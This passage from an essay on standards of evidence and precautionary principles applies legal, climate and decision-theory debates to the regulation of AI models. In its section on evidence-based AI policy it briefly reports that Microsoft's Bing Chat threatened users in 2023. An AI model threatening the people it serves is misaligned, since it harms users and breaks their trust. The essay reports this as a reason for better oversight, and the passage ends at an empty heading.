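Stevens gave two examples to show what he meant by a significant risk. If the odds were one in a billion that a person would die of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water, the risk would clearly not be significant. If the odds were one in a thousand that regularly breathing petrol vapour containing 2% benzene would be fatal, a reasonable person might well consider the risk significant. These odds differ by a factor of a million, and Stevens left OSHA to decide where between them a risk becomes significant.

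Stevens required OSHA to be only just over 50% sure that the risk from benzene at 10 ppm was large enough to matter, and a risk of one in a thousand might be large enough. OSHA did not have to show that this exposure would probably kill any given worker. The test combined a moderate standard of evidence with a fairly low tolerance for risk. Stevens also allowed OSHA to use cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them, and to monitor and medically test workers exposed below the legal limit to find out whether the limit needed tightening.

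OSHA might have met this test with the evidence it had. On the industry witness's figures, two deaths every six years would amount to 15 over a 45-year working life, or 1 in 2,000 for a steady workforce of 30,000. That was an upper estimate, but within a factor of two of Stevens's example of a risk that might be significant. But OSHA never argued that a risk of that size was enough, and Stevens expressly gave no opinion on what findings the evidence could have supported.

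### What did the delay cost?

In January 1981 OSHA deleted the parts of its cancer policy that conflicted with the ruling. It also took the ruling to mean that it should quantify risks whenever possible, according to *OSHA's approach to risk assessment for setting a revised occupational exposure standard*. Better evidence came in April 1987. *Benzene and leukemia* (1987) reported 3.4 times the expected number of leukaemia deaths in a group of exposed workers, and the excess grew with lifetime exposure. That September, in its final rule, *Benzene* (1987), OSHA again cut the limit from 10 ppm to 1 ppm. This time it had found a significant risk, according to *Benzene* (2025), OSHA's proposal to change the rules on respirators. The 1 ppm limit remains in the eCFR, the online edition of American federal regulations.

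The agency therefore arrived at the same number nine years later. Nicholson and Landrigan (1989), in *Quantitative assessment of lives lost due to delay in the regulation*, estimated that exposures above 1 ppm during those years would eventually cause 30 to 490 extra leukaemia deaths. They combined figures on 238,000 exposed workers with three studies of how risk rises with dose.

The upper figure is 16 times the lower one, and both rest on the assumption that a tenth of the dose causes a tenth of the deaths. OSHA relied on a similar assumption in 1978, when it reasoned that lower exposure would mean fewer cases. The estimate also includes some workers exposed to more than 10 ppm, which the old limit already prohibited, so a stricter limit might not have protected all of them. Still, the later evidence mostly supported OSHA. The Synergist's *More Lessons from Early Warnings* (2016) reports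 that the agency's later analysis predicted ten deaths per 1,000 workers even at 1 ppm, ten times the risk that Stevens used as his example.

If those figures are roughly right, the ruling left benzene regulation too lax for several years. Benzene turned out to be dangerous, but that alone doesn't show that OSHA's original policy was good. Stevens pointed out that thousands of workplace substances were known or suspected to cause cancer, and the policy would have required the lowest feasible limit for each, however small the risk.

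Some critics thought the Court should not have asked for numbers. Legal Planet's *Climate Change versus the Benzene Case* (2009) warned that if courts made the same demand of climate regulation, agencies would have to choose between doing nothing and pretending to be more certain than they were. Stevens had tried to avoid this by saying OSHA need not calculate an exact probability. A rough range with its assumptions stated would have been honest and given the Court something to assess. But the criticism is stronger for AI, where there may be no data like those on the exposed workers from which to calculate even a rough range.

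### Do climate scientists ask for too much proof?

Lloyd and colleagues make the strongest recent case for using the balance of probabilities in science. They focus on *attribution*, which means estimating how much human-caused warming contributed to an event such as a heatwave. Scientists usually want a probability of 90% or 95% before claiming such a link, whereas a court hearing a claim for damages needs only a little over 50%. A witness can therefore tell the court that a link is "not proven" when most scientists think it is real, and people with genuine losses may go without compensation.

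They ask the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, to use "more likely than not" routinely in its reports. The IPCC's 2010 guidance had moved the phrase to a footnote. They also argue that non-scientists will understand it, because it means the same in ordinary speech as in a scientific report.

Their best example is a 2019 assessment of tropical cyclones by 11 researchers. Using the conventional standard, which guards against false claims, they had low confidence that human activity had affected the intensity of cyclones in any ocean basin. When they asked instead what was more likely than not, ten of the 11 concluded that the strongest cyclones had become detectably more intense since the early 1980s, and eight concluded that human-caused warming had contributed. The evidence was the same both times, but a coastal planner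 who read only the first answer could easily have concluded that there was nothing to worry about.

Lloyd and colleagues accept the objection that a lower bar will lead scientists to announce more effects that aren't real. They reply that every standard trades false alarms against missed effects, and they don't claim that either error is worse. Courts have already chosen 50%, so scientists who supply evidence to courts should be able to report findings at that level. In an earlier dispute about a new attribution method, Lloyd and Oreskes described critics who feared that the method would loosen accepted standards and even lead people to reject the scientific method. Lloyd and Oreskes answered that whether it is more dangerous to overstate or understate a harm depends on the social context.

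Reporting the probability itself, as Jeffrey advised, would be better still. "More likely than not" covers everything from 51% to near certainty, so a judge learns less from it than from "about 80%".

Lloyd and colleagues are right that a high bar for making a claim can hide useful evidence. An AI tester who thinks a model probably helps novices with dangerous laboratory work, but reports only that the trial found "no significant effect", would mislead readers in the same way. The argument gives less support to 50% as the threshold for acting. Lloyd and colleagues say, of the coronavirus, that a grave or immediate threat may justify acting on less evidence than usual, and that reasoning could also apply when the probability is below 50%.

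### When each part is probable but the whole is not

In civil cases a claimant usually has to prove several things, for example that a company was careless and that its carelessness caused an injury. Suppose these two are independent and each has a probability of 0.7. The probability that both are true is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. A jury that considers them one at a time will find for the claimant, although the claim as a whole is more likely false than true. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen raised this problem in *The Probable and the Provable* (1977).

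A "more likely than not" standard becomes harder to apply reliably as the number of steps in a safety case grows. If five independent steps each have a 0.9 probability of being right, the probability that all five are right is 0.59, which meets the standard. At 0.87 each, it is just under 0.5, which does not, and few people could say whether their confidence in a step was 0.90 or 0.87.

The steps are often not independent, and this can change the answer. If two claims each have a probability of 0.7, the probability that both are true can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7, depending on how they are connected. The legal scholars Ronald Allen and Michael Pardo argue that jurors compare the two sides' explanations as wholes rather than multiplying probabilities, and that the defendant's explanation has uncertain parts too.

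Climate lawsuits show how the problem can arise even with a safeguard. Lloyd and colleagues note that claimants can prove causation by showing that the defendant's conduct doubled the risk of the harm, since about half of such harms would then be due to the conduct. They regard this requirement as a protection against abusive claims. But suppose a court is 60% sure that emissions tripled the risk of a flood, and believes that if they didn't, they had no effect. If the risk tripled, two-thirds of such floods are due to the emissions. Both figures are above 50%, but the chance that emissions caused this particular flood is only 0.6 × 2/3, or 40%.

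Suppose an AI model could cause a biological disaster only if it could supply the method, its explanation was clear enough for a novice, its safeguards failed, and a user could obtain the materials. If each condition has a probability of 0.8 given the ones before it, the probability of all four is 0.41. A regulator who acted only if the whole account was more likely than not would do nothing, despite a 41% chance of disaster. Safety arguments also have several steps, so multiplying their probabilities makes it harder for a developer to prove that a model is safe.

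### The gatecrasher

Cohen also imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, of whom only 499 had paid. The organizers issued no tickets, and there is no evidence about who climbed over the fence. They sue one spectator, chosen at random, for the price of admission. The probability that he did not pay is 50.1%, so on the balance of probabilities he should lose.

Most people think this would be unjust. The organizers could bring the same case against every spectator and win all 1,000 cases, including 499 against people who had paid. Ruling against everyone would still minimize the number of mistakes, since ruling for everyone would produce 501. But the spectator could object that the evidence has nothing to do with him in particular, because it would be the same if he had paid.

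A developer could use the same kind of evidence to argue that, because none of its last 20 models proved dangerous, its next one probably isn't dangerous either. This is a reasonable starting estimate, and a regulator should not ignore it. But the developer could make the same argument whether or not the new model had gained a dangerous ability, and the argument gets weaker the more the new model differs from the earlier ones.

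The unfairness that troubles people in the rodeo case matters less here, because a regulator who restricts a product is not accusing anyone. The stronger reason to reject bare statistics is that accepting them discourages testing. A developer can get better evidence by examining the model, just as the rodeo's organizers could have by issuing tickets. If a good track record were enough for approval, the developer would have little reason to run a test that might give an unwelcome result.

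### Thin evidence

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the probability of a claim from the *weight* of the evidence about it. New evidence may raise or lower the probability, but it adds to the weight either way. One small study and a hundred large ones might both leave a reviewer 51% sure that a model is safe, and the balance of probabilities standard would be met in both cases.

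An estimate of 51% that a model is safe can change more easily when it rests on one study than when it rests on a hundred. Suppose a second study has a likelihood ratio of 4, meaning that its result is four times as probable if the model is safe as if it is dangerous. That result would raise the estimate from 51% to 81%, and an equally strong result in the other direction would lower it to 21%. After a hundred studies, another of the same kind will probably add little to what reviewers already know and move the estimate by at most one or two percentage points.

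If a regulator must decide today and can never revise the decision, a 49% chance of danger implies the same expected losses whatever the weight of the evidence behind it. Weight matters when the regulator can wait or order another test, because thin evidence is usually easier to improve. It also shows how much an estimate depends on the reviewer's starting point. After one weak study, a reviewer who began at 50% will still be near 50%, and "probably safe" may reflect little more than an optimistic first guess.

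A developer that needs to show only a 51% probability of safety has a reason to stop testing as soon as its estimate reaches that level. Civil courts have a partial remedy: when a party fails to produce evidence within its control, a judge or jury may count that failure against it. A regulator could do the same by refusing to accept "probably not dangerous" from a developer that had skipped an obvious and affordable test.

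### What "probably not dangerous" means

A developer who says that a model is probably not capable of helping to cause a catastrophe could mean that there is a 49% chance that it is. With the losses used above, releasing the model would then have an expected loss of 490, compared with 51 for banning it, so "probably not" is too weak a basis for release.

A "more likely than not" standard becomes riskier with repeated use. If ten models each have a 10% chance of being dangerous, each one meets the standard, so a developer could release all ten. But if the risks are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one of the models is dangerous.

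Applying the standard to a claim about risk, as Stevens did, only partly helps. In the earlier example, where the yearly limit was 1 in 10,000, lowering the required confidence from 95% to 51% would raise the overall chance of disaster from about 1 in 200 to about 1 in 20.

The balance of probabilities still works well when the two possible mistakes are about equally bad. A developer who can afford only one of two equally expensive filters should choose the one that is more likely to work better. An investigator with two explanations for a strange test result can check the more likely one first, since checking the wrong one wastes only an afternoon. The standard also suits a court deciding who should pay for damage that an AI system has already done.

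A "more likely than not" verdict can also be useful in a report of findings, if the probability appears beside it. For example, evaluators could write, "The model probably cannot do this, and we put the chance that it can at 15%." Readers would then know which way the evidence points and how much doubt remains.

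## What does a precautionary principle require?

A precautionary principle is any rule that permits or requires protection against a serious harm before scientists have established that the harm will occur. A regulator who waits until a severe harm is more likely than not may not act until it has happened. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* attributes the appeal of precaution partly to past failures. Regulators disregarded the dangers of asbestos, for instance, because nobody had proved that it caused lung disease, and when the proof came it was often too late to prevent the damage.

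Many different rules are called the precautionary principle, and a regulator could satisfy one while breaking another.

### Harm, knowledge and remedy

The philosopher Neil Manson argued in 2002 that every version of the precautionary principle has the same three parts. The *harm condition* describes the damage the rule should prevent. The *knowledge condition* specifies how much evidence there must be that an activity could cause this damage. The *remedy* is what decision-makers should do when both conditions are met.

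Three versions of the precautionary principle have been especially influential. Governments adopted the Rio Declaration at a United Nations conference in 1992. About 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote the Wingspread statement in 1998. In 2000, the European Commission explained how it would apply the principle in the European Union.

| Version | Harm condition | Knowledge condition | Remedy |
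|---|---|---|---|
| Rio Declaration, Principle 15 | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | A threat exists, without full scientific certainty | Do not use the uncertainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures |
| Wingspread statement | Harm to human health or the environment | A threat exists, without full proof of cause and effect | Take precautionary measures, with the burden of proof on those who want the activity |
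| European Commission | Dangerous effects on the environment or on human, animal or plant health | Scientists have identified a possible danger but cannot determine the risk with enough certainty | Take proportionate measures after examining the costs and benefits of acting and not acting, and review them as evidence improves |

Suppose a government applied these rules to the biology model whose tests were inconclusive. Under the Rio wording, extended from the environment to health, the developer could not argue for waiting because nobody is certain, but the government could still decline to act for another reason, such as cost. Under the Wingspread wording, the government should act, and the developer would have to show that the model is safe. The Commission's version would require a scientific assessment first, and then a measure proportionate to the protection the government wants.

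The Wingspread harm condition is also much broader than Rio's, because the harm need not be serious. In an August 2026 newspaper article, *Humanity must adopt safeguards on AI before it gets out of control*, Kyler used the Wingspread wording to call for precaution about AI weapons, surveillance and energy use. These risks differ so much in severity that one remedy could hardly suit them all.

None of the three versions sets a clear standard of evidence. A regulator lacks full certainty whether it is 1% or 99% confident. Wingspread puts the burden of proof on the developer but doesn't specify what the developer has to prove or how convincingly. Some critics have assumed that the developer must prove safety beyond any doubt, which would stop all progress. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a misconception and says that developers need only show safety to a certain threshold,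 but it doesn't say where that threshold should be.

### Cautious beliefs and cautious defaults

Some philosophers would build caution into the standard of evidence by giving signs of danger more weight than signs of safety. This can wrongly make a reviewer almost certain of danger when the evidence is balanced. Suppose a reviewer who thinks danger is 50% likely receives ten pairs of studies, each with one study pointing towards danger and one towards safety, both with a likelihood ratio of 4. If the reviewer weighed them equally, the probability of danger would stay at 50%. If the reviewer counted every study that points towards danger twice, it would rise to 80% after the first pair and more than 99.99% after the tenth. The bioethicists John Harris and Søren Holm objected to this kind of precaution because it would distort beliefs about the world and might do more harm than good in the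 long run.

Regulators can avoid the problem by building caution into a default assumption, which they act on until they have better information. To set a limit for human exposure to a chemical, toxicologists usually take a dose that seems acceptable in animals and divide it by 100. They can use this margin to protect people without believing that people are 100 times as sensitive as rats, and replace it when someone has good enough data.

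Similarly, under a rule-out standard for AI, a developer can apply safeguards to a model while truthfully reporting that it is probably harmless. This follows Jeffrey's advice to report the probability and let the decision depend on what is at stake.

### Does precaution forbid everything?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known objection to precautionary principles. In *Precautions & nature* (2008), he called the strongest versions incoherent. These versions require regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the costs are high. Regulation carries possible risks too. Banning the biology model might prevent an attack, but it might also delay a vaccine. A rule that forbids anything posing a speculative threat to health would therefore forbid both releasing the model and banning it.

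Hardly anyone defends such a rule, since most versions of the precautionary principle apply only to severe dangers. This doesn't fully answer Sunstein, because delaying a vaccine could also pose a severe danger. The philosopher Daniel Steel gave a better answer. He said that a precautionary principle must be *proportional*, which requires consistency and efficiency. Consistency means that the principle must not forbid the very precaution it recommends. Efficiency means that decision-makers should choose the least costly precaution that passes the consistency test.

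In Steel's method, a government starts with a safety target, such as avoiding any disaster that kills thousands of people. It then chooses the weakest knowledge condition that still gives consistent advice. If any conceivable mechanism for harm were enough, the rule would forbid both releasing and banning the model, so the government needs a stricter condition, perhaps a plausible mechanism supported by some test results. The evidence that the model could help an attacker might meet this condition while the evidence that a ban would cause thousands of deaths does not. The rule would then support a restriction. If a filter would meet the safety target, the government would choose it over a ban because it is more efficient.

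This answers the objection that the principle leads to paralysis, and it makes the standard of evidence depend partly on the dangers of the precaution. If the case for the vaccine became stronger, the government would need better evidence against the model before banning it. That seems right, but it brings Steel's principle close to an ordinary weighing of harms. And if the evidence for the two disasters were equally strong, no knowledge condition would distinguish between them.

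Sunstein also thought that weak versions such as Rio's are trivial, because everyone already accepts that a lack of absolute proof doesn't justify inaction. Steel replied that the Rio wording rules out any decision method that leads to inaction under uncertainty, such as a cost-benefit analysis that cannot begin without numerical probabilities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points to many historical cases in which opponents of regulation relied on the lack of conclusive proof. A rule that people keep breaking isn't trivial, though Sunstein is right that it leaves most of the decision open.

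### Planning for the worst case

*Maximin* is a decision rule that needs no probabilities. A decision-maker picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Philosophers have often used it to make the idea of precaution precise.

Suppose a town can keep its old well or drill a new one, and nobody knows whether the rock at the new site contains arsenic.

| | No arsenic | Arsenic |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old well | 6 | 6 |
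| Drill the new well | 8 | −1,000 |

Maximin favours the old well, which is sensible because the new one would bring a small improvement at best and a disaster at worst. Now suppose the town knows that the rock is clean but doesn't know how much water it holds.

| | Good flow | Poor flow |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the old well | 6 | 6 |
| Drill the new well | 15 | 5 |

Maximin still selects the old well, because 6 is better than 5. The town would have to give up a possible gain of 9 to avoid a possible loss of 1, even if geologists were 99% sure of a good flow, because the rule doesn't take probabilities into account.

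In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner proposed that people should use maximin only under four conditions, based on John Rawls's work. The probabilities must be unknown or very unreliable. The decision-makers must care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees. The options they reject must have unacceptable outcomes. The outcomes they consider must be realistic. The arsenic example meets all four conditions. The other example fails the second and third, because the town would care about a gain of 9 and could live with a result of 5.

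Gardiner's conditions make maximin much more plausible, but they also limit its use for AI. The condition that people care little about potential gains may not hold, because many people care a lot about the medical and economic gains they hope for from AI. The condition that threats be realistic requires someone to judge whether the evidence makes a threat credible, and maximin had seemed to make that judgment unnecessary.

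Another philosopher, Greg Bognar, argued that Gardiner's rule is unnecessary. If the town treats the unknown possibilities as equally likely, the new well has an average value of −496 in the arsenic example and 10 in the other, so the town reaches the sensible answer both times. But the averages depend on how the town lists the possibilities. If it listed arsenic, lead and clean rock separately, the probability it assigns to clean rock would fall from a half to a third, even though it had learned nothing about the rock.

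People who want to be cautious can still disagree about which rule to follow. Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher, imagined a lake that seems to be dying for reasons nobody fully understands. The local authorities could add iron acetate, which would harm land animals that drink from the lake. Some scientists think the treatment would save the lake, some think the lake will recover anyway, and others think it will die either way. Hansson gave the death of the lake a value of −12 and the harm to animals a value of −5.

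| | Treatment saves the lake | Lake recovers anyway | Lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

Maximin favours doing nothing, since −12 is better than −17. *Minimax regret* is a rule that compares each result with the best one achievable in the same circumstances. Adding the chemical could leave the authorities at most 5 worse off than that best result, while doing nothing could leave them 7 worse off, so this rule favours the chemical. Hansson preferred maximin because he thought precaution means avoiding the worst case. The economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke preferred minimax regret because it gives some weight to lost benefits. The authorities can't choose between these rules just by applying "better safe than sorry".

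### When experts give a range of probabilities

Decision-makers usually know more than maximin assumes but less than a single probability would suggest. In the example from earlier sections, one reviewer put the chance that a model is dangerous at 3% and another put it at 40%. If both are competent, a regulator could treat the whole range from 3% to 40% as open. Philosophers and statisticians call such a range an *imprecise probability*. With the losses used before, the expected losses at each end are:

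| Option | At 3% | At 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Release without safeguard | 30 | 400 |
| Release with safeguard | 4 | 41 |
| Ban | 97 | 60 |

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave an influential defence of a rule that applies maximin to these expected losses. The regulator finds the highest expected loss for each option and chooses the option with the lowest. Here that is release with the safeguard, at 41. If the safeguard did not exist, the regulator would ban the model, since the highest expected loss is 97 for a ban and 400 for release.

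The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a less cautious rule, which permits any option that is best at some probability within the range. Release with the safeguard is best at every probability from 3% to 40%, so it is the only acceptable choice. If the safeguard were unavailable, release and a ban would both be acceptable, and the regulator would have to choose on other grounds. In that case the rule would reflect the disagreement accurately but give little help to a regulator facing a deadline.

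A third rule takes a weighted average of the best and worst expected losses, with more weight on the worst case the more cautious the regulator wants to be. If release and a ban were the only options, the rule would favor a ban whenever the worst case received more than about 9% of the weight, so even a mildly pessimistic regulator could choose one.

The width of the range can reflect how much is known. If the range shrinks to a single probability, all these rules give the same answer as the ordinary cost-based rule. If it stretches from 0% to 100%, Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule becomes plain maximin. But one person's extreme estimate can change the decision. Suppose a third reviewer is 99% sure that the model is dangerous. The highest expected loss from release with the safeguard rises to 100, and under Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule the regulator should now ban the model. Anyone who uses such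 a rule therefore needs a standard for deciding which estimates to include.

### Peterson's incoherence theorem

Sunstein objected that the precautionary principle gives contradictory advice. Peterson (2006) argued in *The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent* that it conflicts with other requirements of rational choice. He proved that nobody can satisfy a weak precautionary rule together with three conditions he considered reasonable. He called an outcome "fatal" if it is bad enough to call for precaution, and assumed that decision-makers know only roughly how likely each outcome is.

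His precautionary rule applies when two actions could lead to equally bad fatal outcomes. If the outcome is sufficiently more likely under one action, and its likelihood is not negligible, people should prefer the other action. He added three further conditions. First, nobody should prefer an action to one that turns out at least as well in all circumstances. Second, people must be able to rank all their options without circular preferences. Third, the Archimedean condition, as he called it, allows trade-offs: if a good outcome becomes less likely and a merely acceptable one more likely, some reduction in the likelihood of a fatal outcome must exactly make up for the change.

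Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, accepted that the proof of Peterson's theorem is valid but rejected three of its assumptions. He pointed out that the theorem describes decision-makers who can list every possible outcome. Many supporters of the principle think precaution matters most when people can't do this, as when manufacturers began using the chemicals that later damaged the ozone layer.

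He also objected to the Archimedean condition. Peterson himself described precaution as resting on the idea that some outcomes are too bad for any benefit to outweigh. Someone who believes this will refuse to accept a higher chance of a fatal outcome in exchange for ordinary gains. The Archimedean condition expresses the opposite belief, so adding it predictably produces a contradiction.

Boyer-Kassem's third objection uses a leaking nuclear plant and two repair plans. Suppose, for illustration, that plan A would kill the repair team if any one of five devices exploded, and each had a 9% chance of exploding. Plan B would kill the team in only one situation, which has a 15% chance. If no two of these events can happen together, plan A has a 45% chance of killing the team and plan B has a 15% chance, so any cautious person would choose plan B. But Peterson's rule compares only the most likely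 route to disaster under each plan, 9% against 15%, and so favours plan A.

This example shows convincingly that Peterson's rule is a poor statement of precaution, but a better one might still face his problem. Peterson (2017), in *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, stood by his theorem, and Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *The Precautionary Principle Has Not Been Shown to Be Incoherent*, stood by his objections. Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proved similar results for two other plausible formulations. His results show how hard it is to combine the principle with any trade-offs between catastrophic risks and more ordinary goods.

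The dispute therefore depends on whether people should ever accept a slightly higher chance of catastrophe in return for something else. Most people seem to think so. They would probably accept an extra one-in-a-trillion chance of a disaster to cure a common cancer. If so, they regard catastrophe as extremely bad, and they can express this by making *L* very large in the cost-based rule. Those who refuse every such trade have to explain why catastrophe is different in kind from other harms.

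### The ruin argument

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014) argue in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* that the principle should apply only where harm could spread through a whole system and end in ruin on a very large scale. They define *ruin* as a loss from which a system can never recover, such as a gambler losing all his money or a species going extinct. In those cases, they would require anyone who proposes an action to show with near-certainty that it is safe. For local harms, including those from small amounts of nuclear energy, they recommend ordinary risk management.

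They argue in part that a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin may seem acceptable once, but the same reasoning would make it acceptable again. After 10,000 such risks, the chance that ruin has occurred is 63%, and after 50,000 it is more than 99%. They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total ruin as if the ruin were inevitable.

They also argue that ruin is an infinite loss, because it lasts for ever. Any probability of ruin above zero then gives an infinite expected loss, which no finite benefit can outweigh. In the cost-based rule, an infinite *L* lowers the threshold for a ban to zero.

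They also give two arguments that don't depend on infinity. The first is that regulators normally learn from accidents, and nobody can learn from an accident that leaves no survivors. A long record without ruin is therefore weak evidence of safety, just as surviving one round of Russian roulette is. The second is that doubts about scientific models should make people more careful, because an unreliable model leaves more room for very bad outcomes as well as very good ones. This is a good answer to anyone who treats uncertainty as a reason to carry on.

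Treating ruin as an infinite loss creates a serious problem, though. If any chance of ruin is enough to forbid an action, the rule may also forbid not taking it. A new crop might conceivably damage the world's ecosystems, but refusing to develop new crops might conceivably leave people unable to survive a future plant disease. Both options then have an infinite expected loss, so comparing those losses can't show which to choose. This is another form of Sunstein's objection, and Steel's method could handle it only by considering how good the evidence is on each side.

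The argument from repetition also assumes that the risk of each exposure stays about the same. If the first exposure carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of ruin and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the total chance of ruin never exceeds 1 in 5,000, however many exposures follow. Whether people learn to reduce a risk is a factual question that the mathematics of ruin can't settle.

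Taleb and colleagues need a way to dismiss far-fetched risks, and they use nature's track record. The Earth has survived trillions of small variations, so they treat the chance that another would destroy it as practically zero. New technologies have no such record, but Taleb and colleagues would let innovators build one through trials in which mistakes stay local. That is good advice where such trials are possible, but some technologies may be hard to confine.

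Taleb and colleagues argue that genetically modified crops carry a risk of ruin because they can breed with wild plants and spread beyond anyone's control, and most people in a country may eat them. Critics dispute the step from widespread effects to ruin. The risk writer David Ropeik objects that this part of the case is largely speculation, and that none of the studies cited predicts anything like the end of life on Earth (Genetic Literacy Project, *David Ropeik views Nassim Taleb’s odd views on GMOs*). A column in the South African newspaper Daily Maverick (2019) compared the burden of proof to jailing people on suspicion unless they could prove their innocence. Restricting a product is not like jailing a person, but Ropeik's objection is strong because someone still has to judge whether there is enough evidence of possible ruin for the precautionary principle to apply, and Taleb and colleagues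 set no clear bar for that judgement.

### A rule with an exact bar

In 2017, the philosopher Jonathan Birch proposed a precautionary rule that specifies how much evidence it requires. The rule is for deciding which animals the law should protect when scientists are unsure which are *sentient*, or able to have feelings such as pain. It applies to whole *orders*, which are biological groupings such as the decapods (crabs, lobsters and their relatives). Birch would protect every animal in an order once experiments that meet normal scientific standards provide statistically significant evidence of at least one credible indicator of sentience in at least one of its species. One such indicator might be that an animal weighs an injury against other things it wants instead of responding by reflex.

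This rule is cautious because it requires researchers to show little, but it doesn't accept poor experiments. Researchers don't have to show that the animal is probably sentient or study all its relatives. A scientist who thinks crabs are probably not sentient could still agree that the evidence meets the rule's standard.

One objection is that the bar is too low, because an animal might show a single indicator without feeling anything. A positive result could also be due to chance. If researchers tested a creature for ten independent indicators and it had none of them, they would still have about a 40% chance of at least one statistically significant result at the usual 5% level. Replication would reduce this problem but would not help if the indicator itself were misleading. Extending protection from one species to an order of thousands is another large step, and for insects it could affect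 farming and pest control.

Birch's rule may also set the bar too high for animals that nobody has studied. The rule is precautionary about weak evidence, but it doesn't protect an order until someone does the experiments.

In 2021 Birch led a review for the British government that used eight criteria and graded the strength of the evidence, which partly answers the objection about single indicators. Parliament then included octopuses, crabs and their relatives in its 2022 law on animal sentience. Critics who disagreed with Birch's standard of evidence could say exactly which part they would change. An AI developer could write its rules in the same form. For example, it could promise safeguards for a whole family of models if one of them passed one realistic test of dangerous ability.

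### Should AI policy wait for evidence?

The *International AI Safety Report*, an assessment by a large international group of experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" for policymakers. If they act early, their measures may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but waiting for stronger evidence may leave society exposed to harm. The dilemma is real, but the available policies differ greatly in how much evidence they need.

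In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill meant to reduce future risks from advanced AI, and said that policy must rest on "empirical evidence and science". Several members of Congress had opposed the bill, arguing that there was little scientific evidence of such models causing mass casualties. Seventeen researchers led by Rishi Bommasani made a more careful version of the argument that year, writing that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the risks should meet a high standard of evidence.

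The best reason for this view is that a demanding law can do lasting damage if lawmakers have misjudged the danger. A law that restricts models because they might help someone make a weapon achieves little if the same information is easy to find with a search engine. Supporters of evidence-based policy therefore want to measure *marginal risk*, the risk that AI adds to what existing technology allows. They also favour protections that would help whether or not AI is the source of the danger, such as stricter checks by companies that sell biological materials.

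Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the existing evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, for example, the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and many receive money from the industry. Unprecedented disasters leave no evidence until they happen. A regulator who acts only on the available evidence will therefore tend to miss the same kinds of risk each time.

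Casper and colleagues add that industries have used demands for more evidence to delay regulation. They quote a cancer doctor who told Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". This history is a good reason to be suspicious when a company asks for more research, but it doesn't show that the company is wrong, because someone could make the same plea for a harmless product.

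Casper and colleagues draw a useful distinction between *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers can do with their systems, and *process* regulation, which limits how they do it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring nutrition facts on the packet is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, but argue that it is a reason to introduce process regulation, which can require developers to provide more information.

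They list 15 goals of this kind, including a register of advanced models, risk assessments by outsiders, reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. In February 2025 they judged that the European Union's rules fully met nine of the 15, while Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States each met only one. They call the risk of some unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible" beside the possible harms. That seems fair for a register, but less so for all 15 goals together.

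The two sides disagree less about this than their language suggests. Supporters of evidence-based policy now recommend that governments encourage testing before release, make companies disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harms after release and protect independent researchers. They also concede that the tobacco industry exploited uncertainty. The two sides still disagree about how much evidence should justify a restriction on building or releasing a model, which Casper and colleagues leave largely open.

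The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI Snake Oil* (2024) that estimates of the probability of disaster from human-level AI mean little because there are no past cases to check them against. They also rejected the kind of precautionary principle that Taleb and colleagues defend. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they recommended *resilience*, which means strengthening society's ability to prevent harm, limit it and recover from it. Better software security, for instance, protects people from human hackers as well as from AI.

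Their best argument is that resilience makes sense under many predictions. If AI is less dangerous than some people fear, the money spent on security is still useful, while restrictions that keep AI in the hands of a few companies could create new dangers. But the lack of a reliable probability is no reason to act as if the probability were zero. A regulator can work with a range of probabilities, as described above, and may then find that some restrictions are justified. Resilience is also least convincing for the disasters that worry Taleb and colleagues, since a society can't recover from ruin and would have to prevent it.

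In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) rejects both halting AI until risk management is mature and leaving AI unregulated until then, because reaching maturity could take decades. He also thinks it may be impossible to get firm answers about some dangers until systems that clearly pose them exist. He proposes that companies develop safety rules the way they develop products, by releasing an early version, finding its faults and improving it. Many companies have already made *if-then commitments*, which tie safeguards to capability thresholds. Google DeepMind described its framework in 2024 as exploratory and expected it to change significantly.

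This approach suits a field in which knowledge changes quickly, because it leaves room to learn more before making a heavier commitment. Karnofsky accepts that the early rules will often be vague and poorly justified. He suggests that critics focus less on this lack of rigour and more on how often companies revise their rules and whether they resolve the open questions they have listed.

A company can loosen a provisional rule as easily as it can tighten it, and it will be most tempted to loosen it when the rule starts to cost money. Frequent revisions could then look like progress while weakening protection. A company could partly guard against this by stating in advance what evidence would justify removing a safeguard, and by letting someone outside the company judge whether that evidence exists.

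## What can tests show about a harm that has not happened?

A company that promises to remove a safeguard once its test results are good enough has to know what a run of good results can establish. When a harm is common, the company can count cases, as a car maker does when it compares accident rates before and after changing the brakes. There is no such record for the harms that worry people most about AI, such as a biological attack carried out with a model's help, so testers have to work out how much they can conclude from a result of zero.

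### The rule of three

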